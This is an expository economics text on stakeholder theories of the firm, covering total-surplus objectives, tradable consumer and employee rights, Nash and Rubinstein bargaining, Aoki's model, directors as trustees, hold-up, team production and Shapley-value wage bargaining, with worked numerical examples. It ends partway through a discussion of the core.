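Maximising shareholder welfare protects outsiders only as far as shareholders care about them. If shareholders give outsiders no weight, so that every λ is zero, the objective is again market value. Total surplus includes the gains of customers and workers whether or not shareholders care about them. Magill and colleagues are mainly concerned with a large firm that can spend money to make a bad outcome less likely.

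They illustrate the problem with a small desert town that has a single seller of fresh produce. The seller receives a fixed supply each day and can pay for better refrigeration to reduce the risk that heat will spoil it. To put figures on their algebra, suppose the supply is 100 crates, which the seller has already paid for. The first crate is worth $12 to the townspeople, and the value falls steadily to $6 for the hundredth. To sell them all, the seller charges $6 a crate and takes in $600. The produce is worth $900 to the townspeople, so they gain $300.

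Cutting the risk of spoilage by one percentage point therefore brings the seller an average of $6 a day, but it is worth $9 a day to the seller and customers together. Suppose the cost of removing one more point is inversely proportional to the remaining risk, at $6 a day when the risk is 15 per cent and $9 when it is 10 per cent. The seller stops at 15 per cent, although 10 per cent would be best for the town. Moving from 15 to 10 would cost the seller $36.50 a day and bring in only $30 more, but the customers would gain another $15, so maximising profit forgoes a net gain of $8.50 a day.

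The plant's customers in the earlier example paid less for unreliable supply, which gave the owners a reason to prevent breakdowns. The desert town's customers pay only for what is on the shelf that day, so nobody pays the seller to make a full shelf more likely. *Who owns this firm?* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2012), an earlier draft of their theory, traces the difference to what people can trade. The theorem that profit serves everyone requires markets in the underlying causes of success and failure, whose probabilities no firm can change. Real contracts usually depend on outcomes, such as whether a machine broke down, and a firm's spending changes how likely those outcomes are.

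The full model adds workers. A firm first decides how much to spend on raising the probability *q* that it will have a good technology instead of a bad one. It then hires labour and sells its output. Let *C*(*q*) be the cost of achieving *q*, *R* the firm's later profit, *W* the later total surplus and δ the present value of a dollar received later. The subscripts *g* and *b* stand for the good and bad outcomes. A profit maximiser spends until

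*C*′(*q*) = δ(*R*<sub>g</sub> − *R*<sub>b</sub>),

while the best level of spending for everyone together satisfies

*C*′(*q*) = δ(*W*<sub>g</sub> − *W*<sub>b</sub>).

Magill and colleagues prove that *W* rises by more than *R* when the technology improves. Customers gain because greater output lowers the price. Workers usually gain too, through higher wages, if the firm hires more labour, but a more productive firm may need less of it. Even then, customers gain more than workers lose. The profit maximiser therefore always spends too little on prevention.

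This result holds even if the firm takes current prices and wages as given, so it does not depend on the firm overcharging. But if a firm is so small that its failure would not change any price or wage, its customers and workers lose nothing when it fails. The problem would also disappear if the firm could charge buyers exactly what each unit was worth to them, since profit would then include the whole benefit.

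Prevention is hard for a government to subsidise because much of it consists of maintenance, quality control and managers' time, which outsiders cannot easily distinguish from ordinary running costs. Magill and colleagues therefore propose that the firm itself should maximise total surplus. When there is only one firm, this leads to the efficient amount of prevention. It also removes any reason to overcharge customers or underpay workers, because the owners would gain no more than the customers or workers lost.

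### Four conditions and a market in rights

To answer the complaint that a stakeholder objective lets managers justify anything, Magill and colleagues set four conditions for a workable one.

| Condition | How their model meets it |
|---|---|
| Identify well-defined groups close to the firm that its decisions affect | Shareholders, customers and workers |
| Define each group's benefit | Profit, consumers' surplus and workers' surplus |
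| Give the benefits relative weights | Equal weights |
| Give managers a reason to maximise the total | A market price for each group's benefit, and votes for each group |

Because the groups must be well defined, the objective excludes the pollution in Hart and Zingales's example if its victims live all over the world. Magill and colleagues would leave such harm to regulation and taxes.

Choosing the weights is a separate problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes the general task as finding a rule that combines everyone's rankings of the firm's options into one ranking for the firm. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no such rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. Magill and colleagues avoid the difficulty by measuring every gain in money and assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone.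 That makes gains easy to add up, but it treats a dollar lost by a poor worker as no worse than a dollar lost by a rich shareholder. *Stakeholder Theory and the Challenge of Welfare Economics* argues that stakeholder theory has to adopt the methods of welfare economics to be fully respectable, much as directors who serve shareholders already use those of finance.

Magill and colleagues propose measuring the gains of customers and workers by having the firm issue rights that people could trade on a market. Consumer rights would allow the holder to buy the firm's product at the going price, and employee rights would allow the holder to work for the firm at the going wage.

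Suppose the desert town has 100 identical households. Each gains $3 on a day when the produce arrives fresh, so access to the shop is worth an average of $2.55 a day when the risk of spoilage is 15 per cent and $2.70 when it is 10 per cent. Better refrigeration would raise the price of a right accordingly. It would reduce the shop's profit by $6.50 a day but raise the total value of the rights by $15 a day, so a manager told to maximise the sum of the two would buy it.

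The price is informative only if rights are slightly scarce. If every household already has one, nobody needs to buy, and any price up to the full value is possible. Holders would also need votes to replace a manager who ignored them. In an extension of the model where a manager can secretly divert money meant for prevention, the manager needs a larger bonus for success than in a profit-maximising firm. The last steps of prevention cost the most, so they are the most tempting to skip.

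### Unlike stakeholders and rival firms

The rights work less well when people differ. Suppose 50 of the households gain $5 each on a good day and the other 50 gain $1. Customers still gain $300 in total, but if there is a right for every household, each right can sell for no more than the least interested households will pay. The manager therefore counts a gain of only $1 per household, or $100 in total, and chooses a risk of nearly 13 per cent, which is below the profit maximiser's 15 per cent but above the ideal 10. Issuing only 50 rights would make the price reflect the keener households' gain, but it would shut the other 50 out of the shop.

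If the least interested customer gains nothing, rights issued to everyone are worthless and the firm goes back to maximising profit. Magill and colleagues showed in their draft that issuing slightly fewer rights than there are people improves on profit maximisation in that case, because the gain from better investment exceeds the loss to the people excluded.

With several firms, the stakeholder objective has the opposite fault and leads to too much prevention. Suppose a rival shop opens, and on a normal day the two shops' produce creates $1,000 of total surplus. The rival's usual supply would create $600 by itself, so the first shop adds $400. When the first shop's produce spoils, the rival brings in more and creates $700, so the town loses only $300. But a manager who takes the rival's supply as fixed counts a loss of $400 and spends too much to prevent spoilage.

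The manager could correct the error by including the rival's customers, workers and owners in the objective, but Magill and colleagues reject this because firms that look after their rivals' profits would stop competing. They show instead that putting slightly less weight on customers and workers than on profit improves the outcome, under an assumption about how rivals adjust their output. When people differ, rights sell for low prices, which would also reduce this weight, though not necessarily by the right amount. Magill and colleagues also say that rights would need firms with distinct products, workers or locations, which their model of competing firms does not include.

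A firm may be able to pursue everyone's surplus without measuring it. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2023), in *The Stakeholder Corporation and Social Welfare*, argue that simple rules, which have a firm maximise profit within constraints, can direct it towards the total surplus of its customers and suppliers, including workers. They also find that ordinary profit-maximising firms have a competitive edge over firms that accept these constraints.

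## The firm as a bargain among its stakeholders

When a firm's contributors bargain over its plan, several plans would usually leave them all better off than no agreement, so a theory of bargaining has to explain which one they will choose. Applied economists still commonly use the answer the mathematician John Nash gave in 1950.

Suppose a factory's shareholders and workers must agree on one of two plans. Under plan A, the firm pays out most of its earnings. Under plan B, it spends more on a new production line that would give the current workers better jobs. Until the two sides agree, the factory runs at reduced output. The table shows what each side gets, in millions of dollars a year. The workers' figures include both their pay and what better jobs are worth to them.

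| | Shareholders | Workers | Total | Product of gains over disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 60 | 40 | 100 | 30 × 20 = 600 |
| Plan B | 50 | 70 | 120 | 20 × 50 = 1,000 |
| No agreement | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |

A manager who maximises profit chooses plan A, because it pays the shareholders 60 instead of 50. Under Nash's theory, the parties choose plan B, because it makes the product of the two sides' gains larger. The example assumes for now that an industry-wide pay agreement stops the firm from adjusting wages, and that the parties must choose one plan rather than a lottery between the two.

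### Nash's four axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described a negotiation by its feasible set, which contains every pair of payoffs the parties could reach by agreement, and its disagreement point. He measured payoffs in utility, a number that represents how much a person wants each outcome, including outcomes that depend on chance. In the example, utility is simply money. Nash did not model the offers that the parties make. He set conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, which economists now usually state as four axioms:

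- Efficiency: no other feasible agreement is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions gain equally.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility in different units does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the parties' payoffs and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their disagreement payoffs, the parties choose the feasible agreement that maximises

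(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where neither party gets less than its disagreement payoff.

The proof starts by setting both disagreement payoffs at zero and choosing units so that the agreement with the largest product of payoffs is (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and (1, 1) otherwise, and the product of their expected payoffs would exceed 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which no payoffs add up to more than 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1). Removing the extra options does not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the agreement in the original set.

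*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that the result is the same if the efficiency axiom is replaced with a requirement only that each party gains from the agreement.

Nash's rule differs most clearly from the welfare sum in its scale invariance, which means that changing how much a dollar to each party counts doesn't change the plan it selects. If an analyst counted a dollar to the workers as a quarter of a dollar to the shareholders, the total gain would be 35 under plan A and 32.5 under plan B, so the welfare sum would switch to plan A. The products would fall to 150 for plan A and 250 for plan B, so Nash's rule would still select plan B.

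Symmetry is the axiom that economists most often drop, because one side may be a better negotiator. In 1972, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a weighted version that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)<sup>α</sup>(*u*₂ − *d*₂)<sup>1−α</sup>,

where α is the first party's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. Equal power gives Nash's original rule. In the example, the shareholders get plan A only if their α exceeds about 0.69.

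Negotiators have no obvious reason to care about the product of their gains from agreement, but an older argument leads to the same choice. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes this argument, which Frederik Zeuthen put forward in 1930 and Harsanyi developed. Suppose the shareholders demand plan A and the workers demand plan B. Compared with giving way themselves, the shareholders would gain 10 if the workers gave way and lose 20 if both sides held out. The workers would gain 30 if the shareholders gave way and also lose 20 if both sides held out. The shareholders have less to gain for the same risk, so they give way first.

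The same reasoning shows why the disagreement point matters so much. Suppose the shareholders could earn 45 during a dispute, perhaps because a second factory can take over some of the orders. They would now lose only 5 by holding out, so the workers give way and the firm chooses plan A. Nash's rule gives the same result, since the products are now 15 × 20 = 300 for plan A and 5 × 50 = 250 for plan B. The firm chooses plan A even though neither plan has changed and plan B still has the larger total.

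The parties could do better still by this measure if they chose by lottery. A lottery with a 7/12 chance of plan A gives the shareholders an average gain of 10.8 and the workers 32.5, for a product of 352, so Nash's rule prefers the lottery to either plan. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects that no one who maximises expected utility could have that preference, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of its outcomes' utilities and cannot exceed the highest of them. A firm that follows Nash's rule therefore does not maximise the expected value of any one quantity, even though it maximises the product of the parties' average gains.

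Peitler proposes a rule that avoids this by expressing each party's gain as a fraction of the most that party could gain, then adding up the fractions. When the shareholders' disagreement payoff is 45, plan A scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and plan B scores 0.33 + 1 = 1.33. The rule selects plan A, since no lottery has a higher score.

This scoring rule violates Nash's fourth axiom. Suppose a new plan C would pay the shareholders 75 and leave the workers with their disagreement payoff of 20. The shareholders' largest possible gain would rise from 15 to 30, so plan A's score would fall to 0.9 and plan B's to 1.17, while plan C would score 1. The choice would switch from A to B because C was added, even though nobody chooses C. Peitler thinks consistency about risk matters more than the axiom, and that people who favour a coin toss often value the openness of the procedure, which they could count as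 part of the outcome.

### When the parties can pay each other

If the disagreement payoffs are again 30 and 20 but the firm can adjust wages, the parties can choose plan B for its total of 120 and divide the money differently. Each side first gets its disagreement payoff, which uses up 50, and they split the remaining 70 equally. The shareholders get 65 and the workers 55. The workers accept $15 million a year less in pay than plan B would otherwise provide, but they are still better off than under plan A. The shareholders get more than the 60 they could have earned by maximising profit.

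If the shareholders could earn 45 during a dispute, the split would move to 72.5 and 47.5, but the firm would still choose plan B. Unequal bargaining power also changes the split but not the choice of plan. With a share α of the gains, the shareholders get 30 + 70α, which is less than 60 if α is below 3/7. Shareholders in that position would rather impose plan A than bargain, if the law let them. If they had that right, plan A would become the disagreement point, and the parties would have only the extra 20 from plan B to divide. An equal split would then give the shareholders 70 and the workers 50.

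When parties can make transfers freely and enforce contracts, they will agree on the plan with the largest total surplus, and their bargaining power affects only how they divide it. Nash argued that two people who can use money should choose the exchange of goods with the largest total value and then use cash to divide the gains. Ronald Coase gave the argument its best-known general form in a 1960 article about how people deal with harm to their neighbours.

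Under these conditions, a profit maximiser chooses plan B too. If shareholders could make the workers a final offer, they would propose plan B with pay that left the workers barely more than 20, and keep nearly 100 themselves. The two models therefore lead to different plans only when something limits transfers or contracts. For example, workers may have no savings and be unable to live on lower pay while they wait for better jobs. They may also fear that the firm will cut their pay now and cancel the production line later, which is a form of hold-up.

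Even with free transfers, the result covers only the people who are already bargaining. In the job market model in *Workers as Partners* (Del Prato and Fleurbaey, 2024), firms and workers need time to find each other. Once a worker has a job, bargaining power only divides a fixed gain between that worker and the firm. But if firms promise workers a larger share, hiring becomes less profitable. When firms are free to enter and leave the market, fewer of them operate and job seekers find fewer vacancies. If entry is limited, firms that promise workers more can also raise pay at other firms, because unemployed workers have better jobs to hope for. The way each firm divides its gains with workers can therefore change how much the whole market produces.

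### Offers and counter-offers

Nash's axioms describe an agreement but not how selfish people would arrive at it. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein supplied a procedure, which Binmore and colleagues explain in detail. The two sides take turns making offers until one side accepts, with a delay after each refusal. Nothing forces them to stop, but each side would rather have its gain sooner.

Suppose the shareholders and workers use this procedure to divide the 70 that plan B adds to their disagreement payoffs. Let δ be the present value of a dollar of gain received one round later, the same for both sides, and let *x* be the fraction that the side making an offer can secure. A side that refuses an offer makes the next one and secures *x* then, which is worth δ*x* now. The proposer therefore needs to offer δ*x* and no more, and keeps the rest:

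*x* = 1 − δ*x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

If δ is 0.9 and the shareholders go first, they propose to keep 36.8 and give the workers 33.2, and the workers accept at once. If offers come faster, so that δ rises to 0.99, the split is 35.2 and 34.8. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the advantage of going first disappears and each side's share approaches 35, as in Nash's solution.

The split approaches Nash's solution even when the parties cannot transfer money one for one, as long as they have enough possible agreements to choose from. When both sides are equally patient, the offers that the shareholders and the workers would each make have the same product of gains. The two offers move closer together as the delay shrinks. They can meet only where the product is largest, because the product keeps rising towards that point from either side.

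Rubinstein's model also gives bargaining power a definite meaning. When offers are very frequent, each party's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate. If the shareholders discount the future at 5 per cent a year and the workers at 10 per cent, the shareholders get two-thirds of the 70. Their total payoff is then 76.7, and the workers' is 43.3. Workers with rent to pay and no strike fund discount the future heavily, so they are in a weak position however skilled their negotiators are.

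*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares this model with one in which the parties hurry because talks might collapse, and finds that both approach Nash's solution if the disagreement point is chosen correctly. The correct point is what the parties receive while the dispute continues if impatience drives them, or what they would receive after a collapse if they fear one.

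Neither is necessarily what a party could get by walking away. Binmore and colleagues explain that an outside offer matters only if it is better than what the party would get by bargaining. Suppose the shareholders still earn 30 during a dispute but could sell the factory for the equivalent of 45 a year. They already expect 65 from bargaining, so the workers can ignore a threat to sell. If the offer were 70, the threat would be credible, and the workers would have to give the shareholders 70 and keep 50. Economists who study wages often treat every outside opportunity as the disagreement point, which can exaggerate its effect on pay.

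The procedure gives less guidance when the parties cannot adjust wages and must choose between two plans. If both sides are patient, the shareholders can insist on plan A for ever, and the workers' best reply is to accept it at once. An outcome in which the workers insist on plan B and the shareholders accept is equally stable. Binmore and colleagues give a similar example in which two people can divide a dollar only into whole cents. If they lose less than one per cent of the value by waiting a round, any division can be a stable outcome. Nash's rule still selects plan B in the factory example, but the case for the rule then rests on the axioms or on Zeuthen's argument, not on Rubinstein's model.

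### The surplus that shareholders and employees share

Masahiko Aoki, a Japanese economist, applied this theory to the ordinary company. Morioka (2018), in *From the optimal planning theory to the theory of the firm*, traces how he came to do so. In his first book on economics, published in 1971, Aoki studied how a planner should exchange information with production units to maximise an objective the planner already had. By his second book, in 1978, he thought people take part in such exchanges because they share in the benefits. He therefore modelled the firm's objective as the outcome of a collective bargain between employees and shareholders, with the executive manager as mediator.

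Aoki's *A Model of the Firm as a Stockholder-Employee Cooperative Game* (1980) brought the idea to an international audience, and his 1984 book, *The Co-operative Game Theory of the Firm*, developed it. Employees who have worked together for years know one another, the machines and the customers, and much of that knowledge is useless elsewhere. Combined with the shareholders' capital, this knowledge produces more than the two groups could earn apart. Aoki called the difference organisational rent. It exists only while both groups stay, so neither can claim to have produced it alone.

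The manager's task is to find the plan and division of rent that the two groups would reach if each had able negotiators. Aoki used Zeuthen and Harsanyi's bargaining process, which leads to Nash's solution. The bargain covers prices, investment, growth and employment as well as wages, because all of these affect how much rent there is and who receives it.

In the factory example, the firm grows faster under plan B. If the two sides settled wages first and the manager then chose growth to suit the shareholders, the firm would choose plan A. The workers would give up $15 million a year in pay to get plan B, but only if one agreement settled both pay and growth.

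Settling wages separately can also make the firm too small. Take the cloth firm from earlier, which sells 10 − *P* metres at a price of *P* bushels of grain, and suppose its cost of 2 bushels per metre is what its weavers could earn elsewhere. The rent is largest at a price of 6, when the firm sells 4 metres and has 16 bushels to divide. If the weavers get half, they earn 2 bushels more per metre than they could elsewhere. But if they negotiate that extra pay in advance, and the manager then maximises profit treating the full wage of 4 as a cost, the firm raises its price to 7 and sells 3 metres. The owners get 9 bushels and the weavers get 6 in extra pay, so the rent falls from 16 to 15. Aoki's book compares this arrangement, in which the shareholders' manager sets policy after unions have bargained over pay, with one in which the manager mediates over everything.

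The manager can maximise the rent first and divide it afterwards if each side's utility is the rent it receives raised to a fixed power. A lower exponent means a more cautious party, and each side's share of the rent is proportional to its exponent. If the exponent is 1 for the shareholders and 0.5 for the workers, the workers get a third of the rent, whatever its size. With other attitudes to risk, a plan with slightly less rent may allow a division that gives a higher product of utilities.

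Existing employees' interests can also differ from those of potential recruits. Suppose each metre of cloth needs one weaver, and demand rises so that the firm can sell 14 − *P* metres. The firm would maximise the rent, at 36 bushels, by charging 8 and hiring two more weavers. Half of that, shared among six weavers, would be 3 bushels each. If the firm hired nobody and charged 10, the rent would be only 32, but half of it would give each of the four existing weavers 4. For this reason, Aoki's model predicts that firms may at first respond to higher demand by raising prices instead of output. It also predicts that firms grow more slowly when their workers have more bargaining power. The existing weavers might welcome newcomers who received only the outside wage, but the firm would then have two pay scales for the same work.

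Aoki's model treats the manager as a neutral referee, which is its least realistic assumption. Managers often gain more than workers or shareholders from running a larger company. A manager with that interest would favour more growth than the two sides would have negotiated.

### Directors as trustees

Real negotiations take time, and agreements are expensive to write and enforce. If an agreement on plan B cost the factory's two sides $8 million a year, they would get 61 and 51 instead of 65 and 55. If it cost more than $20 million, their combined total would be higher under plan A with no negotiation. Salas-Fumás (2021), in *Directors as Trustees*, argues that these costs would make continual bargaining among a company's stakeholders impractical, and that writers on business strategy usually ignore them.

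The proposed remedy is for directors to work out the Nash solution themselves. They would stop being agents of the shareholders and become trustees of the whole business, with a duty to apply the agreement the stakeholders would have reached. Salas-Fumás contrasts this with a board on which each group's representatives negotiate, as employees' representatives do in parts of Europe.

The trustees would first choose output and inputs to maximise the total value created, by using more of each input until its extra contribution to what customers receive equals its value elsewhere. They would then pay each contributor *i* the amount

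*S*<sub>i</sub> = *v*<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>i</sub>*N*,

where *v*<sub>i</sub> is what the contribution would earn elsewhere, α<sub>i</sub> is the contributor's bargaining power and *N* is the value that the firm adds beyond everyone's alternatives. Customers receive a share of *N* too, on top of what they would gain from the best rival product. All the shares add up to one.

An ordinary price usually cannot both lead people to buy the right amount and divide the gains correctly. Salas-Fumás suggests charging a fixed fee for the right to buy, plus a low price per unit. With its original demand, the cloth firm could charge 2 bushels a metre, which only covers its costs, and sell 8 metres. Customers would gain 32 bushels before the fee, and fees totalling 16 would split that equally between them and the owners. The owners would earn as much as they do by charging 6 a metre, but customers would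 gain 16 instead of 8. This works only if customers buy more than one unit each and cannot resell the cloth to people who have not paid the fee.

Trustees would need to know what each group would get without an agreement, and the groups would have reasons to mislead them. If the factory's workers would get 20 without an agreement but convinced the directors that the figure was 30, an equal division of the gains would give them 60 instead of 55. Negotiation partly checks such claims, because workers who exaggerate must be willing to hold out.

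The trustees must also choose the weights. Salas-Fumás suggests that equal shares may earn more trust than shares based on power, but notes that groups can press for the division they would get by negotiating. Shareholders who could win two-thirds of the factory's gains would reject an equal split unless a negotiation cost more than $17.5 million a year. Directors might give extra weight to people who have invested in skills or equipment that only this firm can use, to encourage them to keep investing.

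With more than two parties, it is not clear which agreement the trustees should copy. Nash's axioms and product extend easily to any number of people, but Rubinstein's result does not. Binmore and colleagues report an example by Avner Shaked in which three people take turns proposing a division, and all must agree. If a gain is worth at least half as much one round later, every possible division is a stable outcome. Directors who choose Nash's solution for shareholders, workers and customers are therefore making a judgement about what is fair. Salas-Fumás accepts that the axioms are the only justification for that solution.

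People would also have to trust the directors more than they trust managers who serve shareholders. Those managers keep many promises to workers and suppliers because doing so is profitable, but directors acting as trustees are supposed to keep them even at the expense of profit. Salas-Fumás expects bad trustees to be restrained by the courts, by competition from other firms, and by the threat that stakeholders will negotiate for themselves and remove the directors. That last threat works only for groups that can organise. People harmed by pollution often can't, so Salas-Fumás would rely on government bans, rules and subsidies to protect them.

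## How stakeholder bargaining breaks down

Nash's solution divides existing gains among parties who each have something to withhold. In a firm, people have to invest before they know how they will divide the gains, and they can spend money to strengthen their own bargaining position. With three or more parties, some can combine against the rest. Some stakeholders, such as neighbours, may have nothing to bargain with.

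### Hold-up

Suppose a factory owns the design of a component, and its supplier can spend money on making the component better. If the supplier spends *x* thousand dollars, the factory saves 20√*x* thousand. The best amount for the two firms together is $100,000, which saves $200,000. They can't describe the improvement precisely enough to fix a price in advance, so they settle the price afterwards. By then the supplier has already spent the money, so the cost no longer affects the bargain. An equal split of the savings gives the supplier 10√*x* thousand, so it does best by spending only $25,000. The net gain falls from $100,000 to $75,000.

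Economists call this hold-up, which means taking advantage of a partner who has already made an investment worth little elsewhere. The factory ends up with $50,000, the same as if it had been able to promise to refund the supplier's costs and split the rest equally. The supplier gets $25,000, instead of the $50,000 it would have received with that promise.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power company that could save on transport by building its plant next to a coal mine. The power company and the mining company can sign a long-term coal contract, but they cannot list every impurity that might matter later. Ten years on, the power company may find that high-ash coal is expensive to burn. The contract allows the mining company to supply that coal, which is cheaper to mine, so it can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. A power company that expects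 this may build between several mines instead and pay more for transport every year.

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explained how ownership can help. They defined the owner of an asset as whoever decides everything about its use that contracts leave open. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal and replace a manager who refuses, so it can safely build next door. But the mine's manager, now an employee, has less reason to look for new ideas, because she needs permission to try them and the owner can demand a share of the gains before agreeing. Under their property-rights theory, control should go to the party whose investment matters most, unless a contract can secure that investment directly.

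Ownership changes the disagreement point. If the supplier owned the component's design, it could sell to other customers during a dispute. Suppose those sales would earn it 60 per cent of what the factory would have saved, or 12√*x*. A deal with the factory would add half of the remaining 8√*x*, for a total of 16√*x*, so the supplier would spend $64,000 and the net gain would rise to $96,000. The factory's own engineers would then have less reason to improve the design.

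The same trade-off appears when a government decides whether to run its own prisons. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that a private contractor has more reason both to develop good rehabilitation programmes and to save money by hiring unqualified guards. They cited evidence of more violence in private prisons and concluded that the case for private maximum-security prisons is weak.

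In theory, a contract could make ownership unnecessary. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that a contract can have the mine announce its costs, let the plant challenge the figure, and set fines that make honesty the best choice for both. Hart knows of no company that has used such a contract and concludes that people are less rational than these models assume.

A more practical limit is that nobody can own a person. In one of Hart's examples, a project costs $100 and will yield $120, but only if its manager stays to the end. She borrows the $100 and halfway through threatens to leave unless the lender reduces the debt. With equal bargaining power, they agree that she will repay $60. A lender who foresees this refuses the loan, so a worthwhile project never starts. Tirole (2001), in *Corporate Governance*, lists this problem, that firms can credibly promise investors too little of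 their income, among the main obstacles to sharing control with stakeholders. Employees who control a firm can reward themselves with perks that a lender's contract cannot easily forbid.

Firms can reduce the problem by offering collateral or by letting control change hands. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that venture capitalists' contracts with start-ups often tie control to the company's performance. Investors take control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and founders keep or regain control if the company does well.

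### A board that answers to no single group

Ownership is a poor remedy when several people must all make investments they cannot recover. Blair and Stout (1999), in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, give the example of researchers developing a drug together. If they agree on equal shares in advance, each has a reason to slack. In a team of ten, work that costs a researcher $1,000 and adds $5,000 to the drug's value brings that researcher only $500. If they wait until later to divide the gains, they waste time and money fighting over them. If one researcher owns the venture, the others fear she will keep all the gains, and she may do better by threatening to sell the venture than by working on it.

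Blair and Stout argue that a public corporation solves this problem by giving no team member control. The corporation itself owns the assets, and a board of directors has the final say over how to use them and divide the gains. Founders who accept this give up real power. By 1985, for example, Apple's board had stripped co-founder Steve Jobs of his day-to-day responsibilities. Founders accept the arrangement because others will invest more if no team member can seize the results. Directors rarely have to rule on disputes, since the risk of an ill-informed ruling encourages the parties to settle.

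A board can be worth having even if it wastes half the gains, because the team is still better off than under an owner whose power deters nearly all investment by the others. The board may also divide the gains unfairly. Each essential contributor must get slightly more than they could elsewhere, but Blair and Stout accept that how the rest is divided may depend on political power.

Such boards may not be neutral. In American companies only shareholders elect the directors, and normally only shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. Blair and Stout reply that these voting rights are weak in practice and that the lawsuits benefit everyone with a stake in the company. Shareholders have become much more powerful since Blair and Stout wrote, although *Team Production Revisited* (2021) maintains that the theory still describes companies well. *The Normative Desirability of The Mediating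 Hierarch* (2015) makes a separate criticism, that the theory is better at explaining who makes a company's decisions than how they should make them.

### Paying for a stronger threat

Even when nobody needs to invest in production, the parties may invest in their ability to endure a dispute. In the earlier factory example, the shareholders and workers would get $30 million and $20 million a year during a dispute, and an equal split of the gains gave them $65 million and $55 million. Suppose the shareholders can spend $5 million a year on a standby plant that would earn them an extra $15 million during a dispute, and the workers can spend the same amount on a strike fund that would provide them with the same extra income. The table shows what each side gets after subtracting the costs of its preparations, in millions of dollars.

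| | Workers have no strike fund | Workers have a strike fund |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders have no standby plant | Shareholders 65, workers 55 | Shareholders 57.5, workers 57.5 |
| Shareholders have a standby plant | Shareholders 67.5, workers 47.5 | Shareholders 60, workers 50 |

Each side does better by preparing, whatever the other does, because its share rises by half of any improvement in its disagreement payoff. When both prepare, they divide the gains as before and have wasted $10 million. Both would benefit from a binding agreement to send disputes to an arbitrator, provided the arbitrator ignored how long each side could hold out. Fixed shares would also remove the reason to prepare, but they would bring back the temptation to slack.

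Firms can also weaken their workers' position by hiring too many of them. *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993) models a firm that negotiates with each worker separately. Workers can quit at any time, and the firm can dismiss them but cannot replace them before production starts. In the simplest example, one worker produces 6 units of output and two produce 7. Each worker could earn 2 elsewhere.

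If wages were fixed at 2, the firm would hire one worker and make a profit of 4. When it has to bargain, it splits the gain of 4 with that worker, paying a wage of 4 and keeping 2. Now suppose it hires two workers at a wage *w*. Its profit is 7 − 2*w*, and if one of them left it would fall back to a profit of 2. An equal split of the gain from keeping each worker requires

(7 − 2*w*) − 2 = *w* − 2,

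so *w* is 7/3 and profit is also 7/3. The firm therefore hires the second worker, who adds only 1 unit of output and could have produced 2 elsewhere. It does so because neither worker can now threaten to take away most of the output by leaving.

In a larger example, *n* workers produce 10√*n* and could each earn 1 elsewhere. The firm would hire 25 workers at a fixed wage of 1, but it hires 44 when pay is set by bargaining. Total surplus falls from 25 to about 22. The workers gain almost nothing from bargaining because pay drops almost to the outside wage, leaving nearly all the surplus to the firm. For similar reasons, the firm buys too little equipment if more equipment would make additional workers more valuable.

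The wages in this model match a well-known rule for dividing gains among any number of people, the Shapley value. It pays each party the average of what that party adds to the group, taken over every order in which the parties could join. If *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* can produce without anyone else, party *i* of *n* parties receives

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

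where |*S*| is the number of people in *S* and the sum covers every group that does not include *i*. For the firm with two workers, Ada and Bo, there are six possible orders.

| Order of joining | Firm adds | Ada adds | Bo adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, Ada, Bo | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Firm, Bo, Ada | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Ada, firm, Bo | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Bo, firm, Ada | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ada, Bo, firm | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bo, Ada, firm | 3 | 2 | 2 |
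| Average | 7/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 |

In *Intra firm bargaining and shapley values*, Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2019) proved that Stole and Zwiebel's sequence of one-to-one negotiations does not lead to this division, as Stole and Zwiebel had believed it did. Workers who negotiate early get more than those who negotiate late, and more than the firm. Brügemann and colleagues designed another procedure, the Rolodex game, that does produce the Shapley value. The overhiring result depends on the wages, so it still holds for firms that bargain this way.

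Stole and Zwiebel note that the firm would hire the right number of workers if it could commit to a number of jobs and if workers could pay in advance for the extra wages they expected to win. Few workers have the money to do so. A union that bargained for everyone at once would also remove the motive to overhire, because the firm would receive half the total surplus and would want it to be as large as possible. In the two-worker example, the firm would then hire one worker and earn 2, and total surplus would rise from 3 to 4. But the firm earns 7/3 by overhiring and negotiating with each worker separately, so it has a reason to resist the union.

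### When every division can come apart

Parties can combine to bargain, as workers do in a union. Economists say a division is in the *core* if no group of any size could leave and secure more for its members than the division gives them. With three or more parties, there may be no such division.

Suppose an engineer, a sales agent and a financier earn $120,000 a year together. Any two of them could earn $100,000 without the third, and none could earn anything alone. If their shares are *a*, *b* and *c*, the core requires

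*a* + *b* ≥ 100, *b* + *c* ≥ 100 and *a* + *c* ≥ 100.

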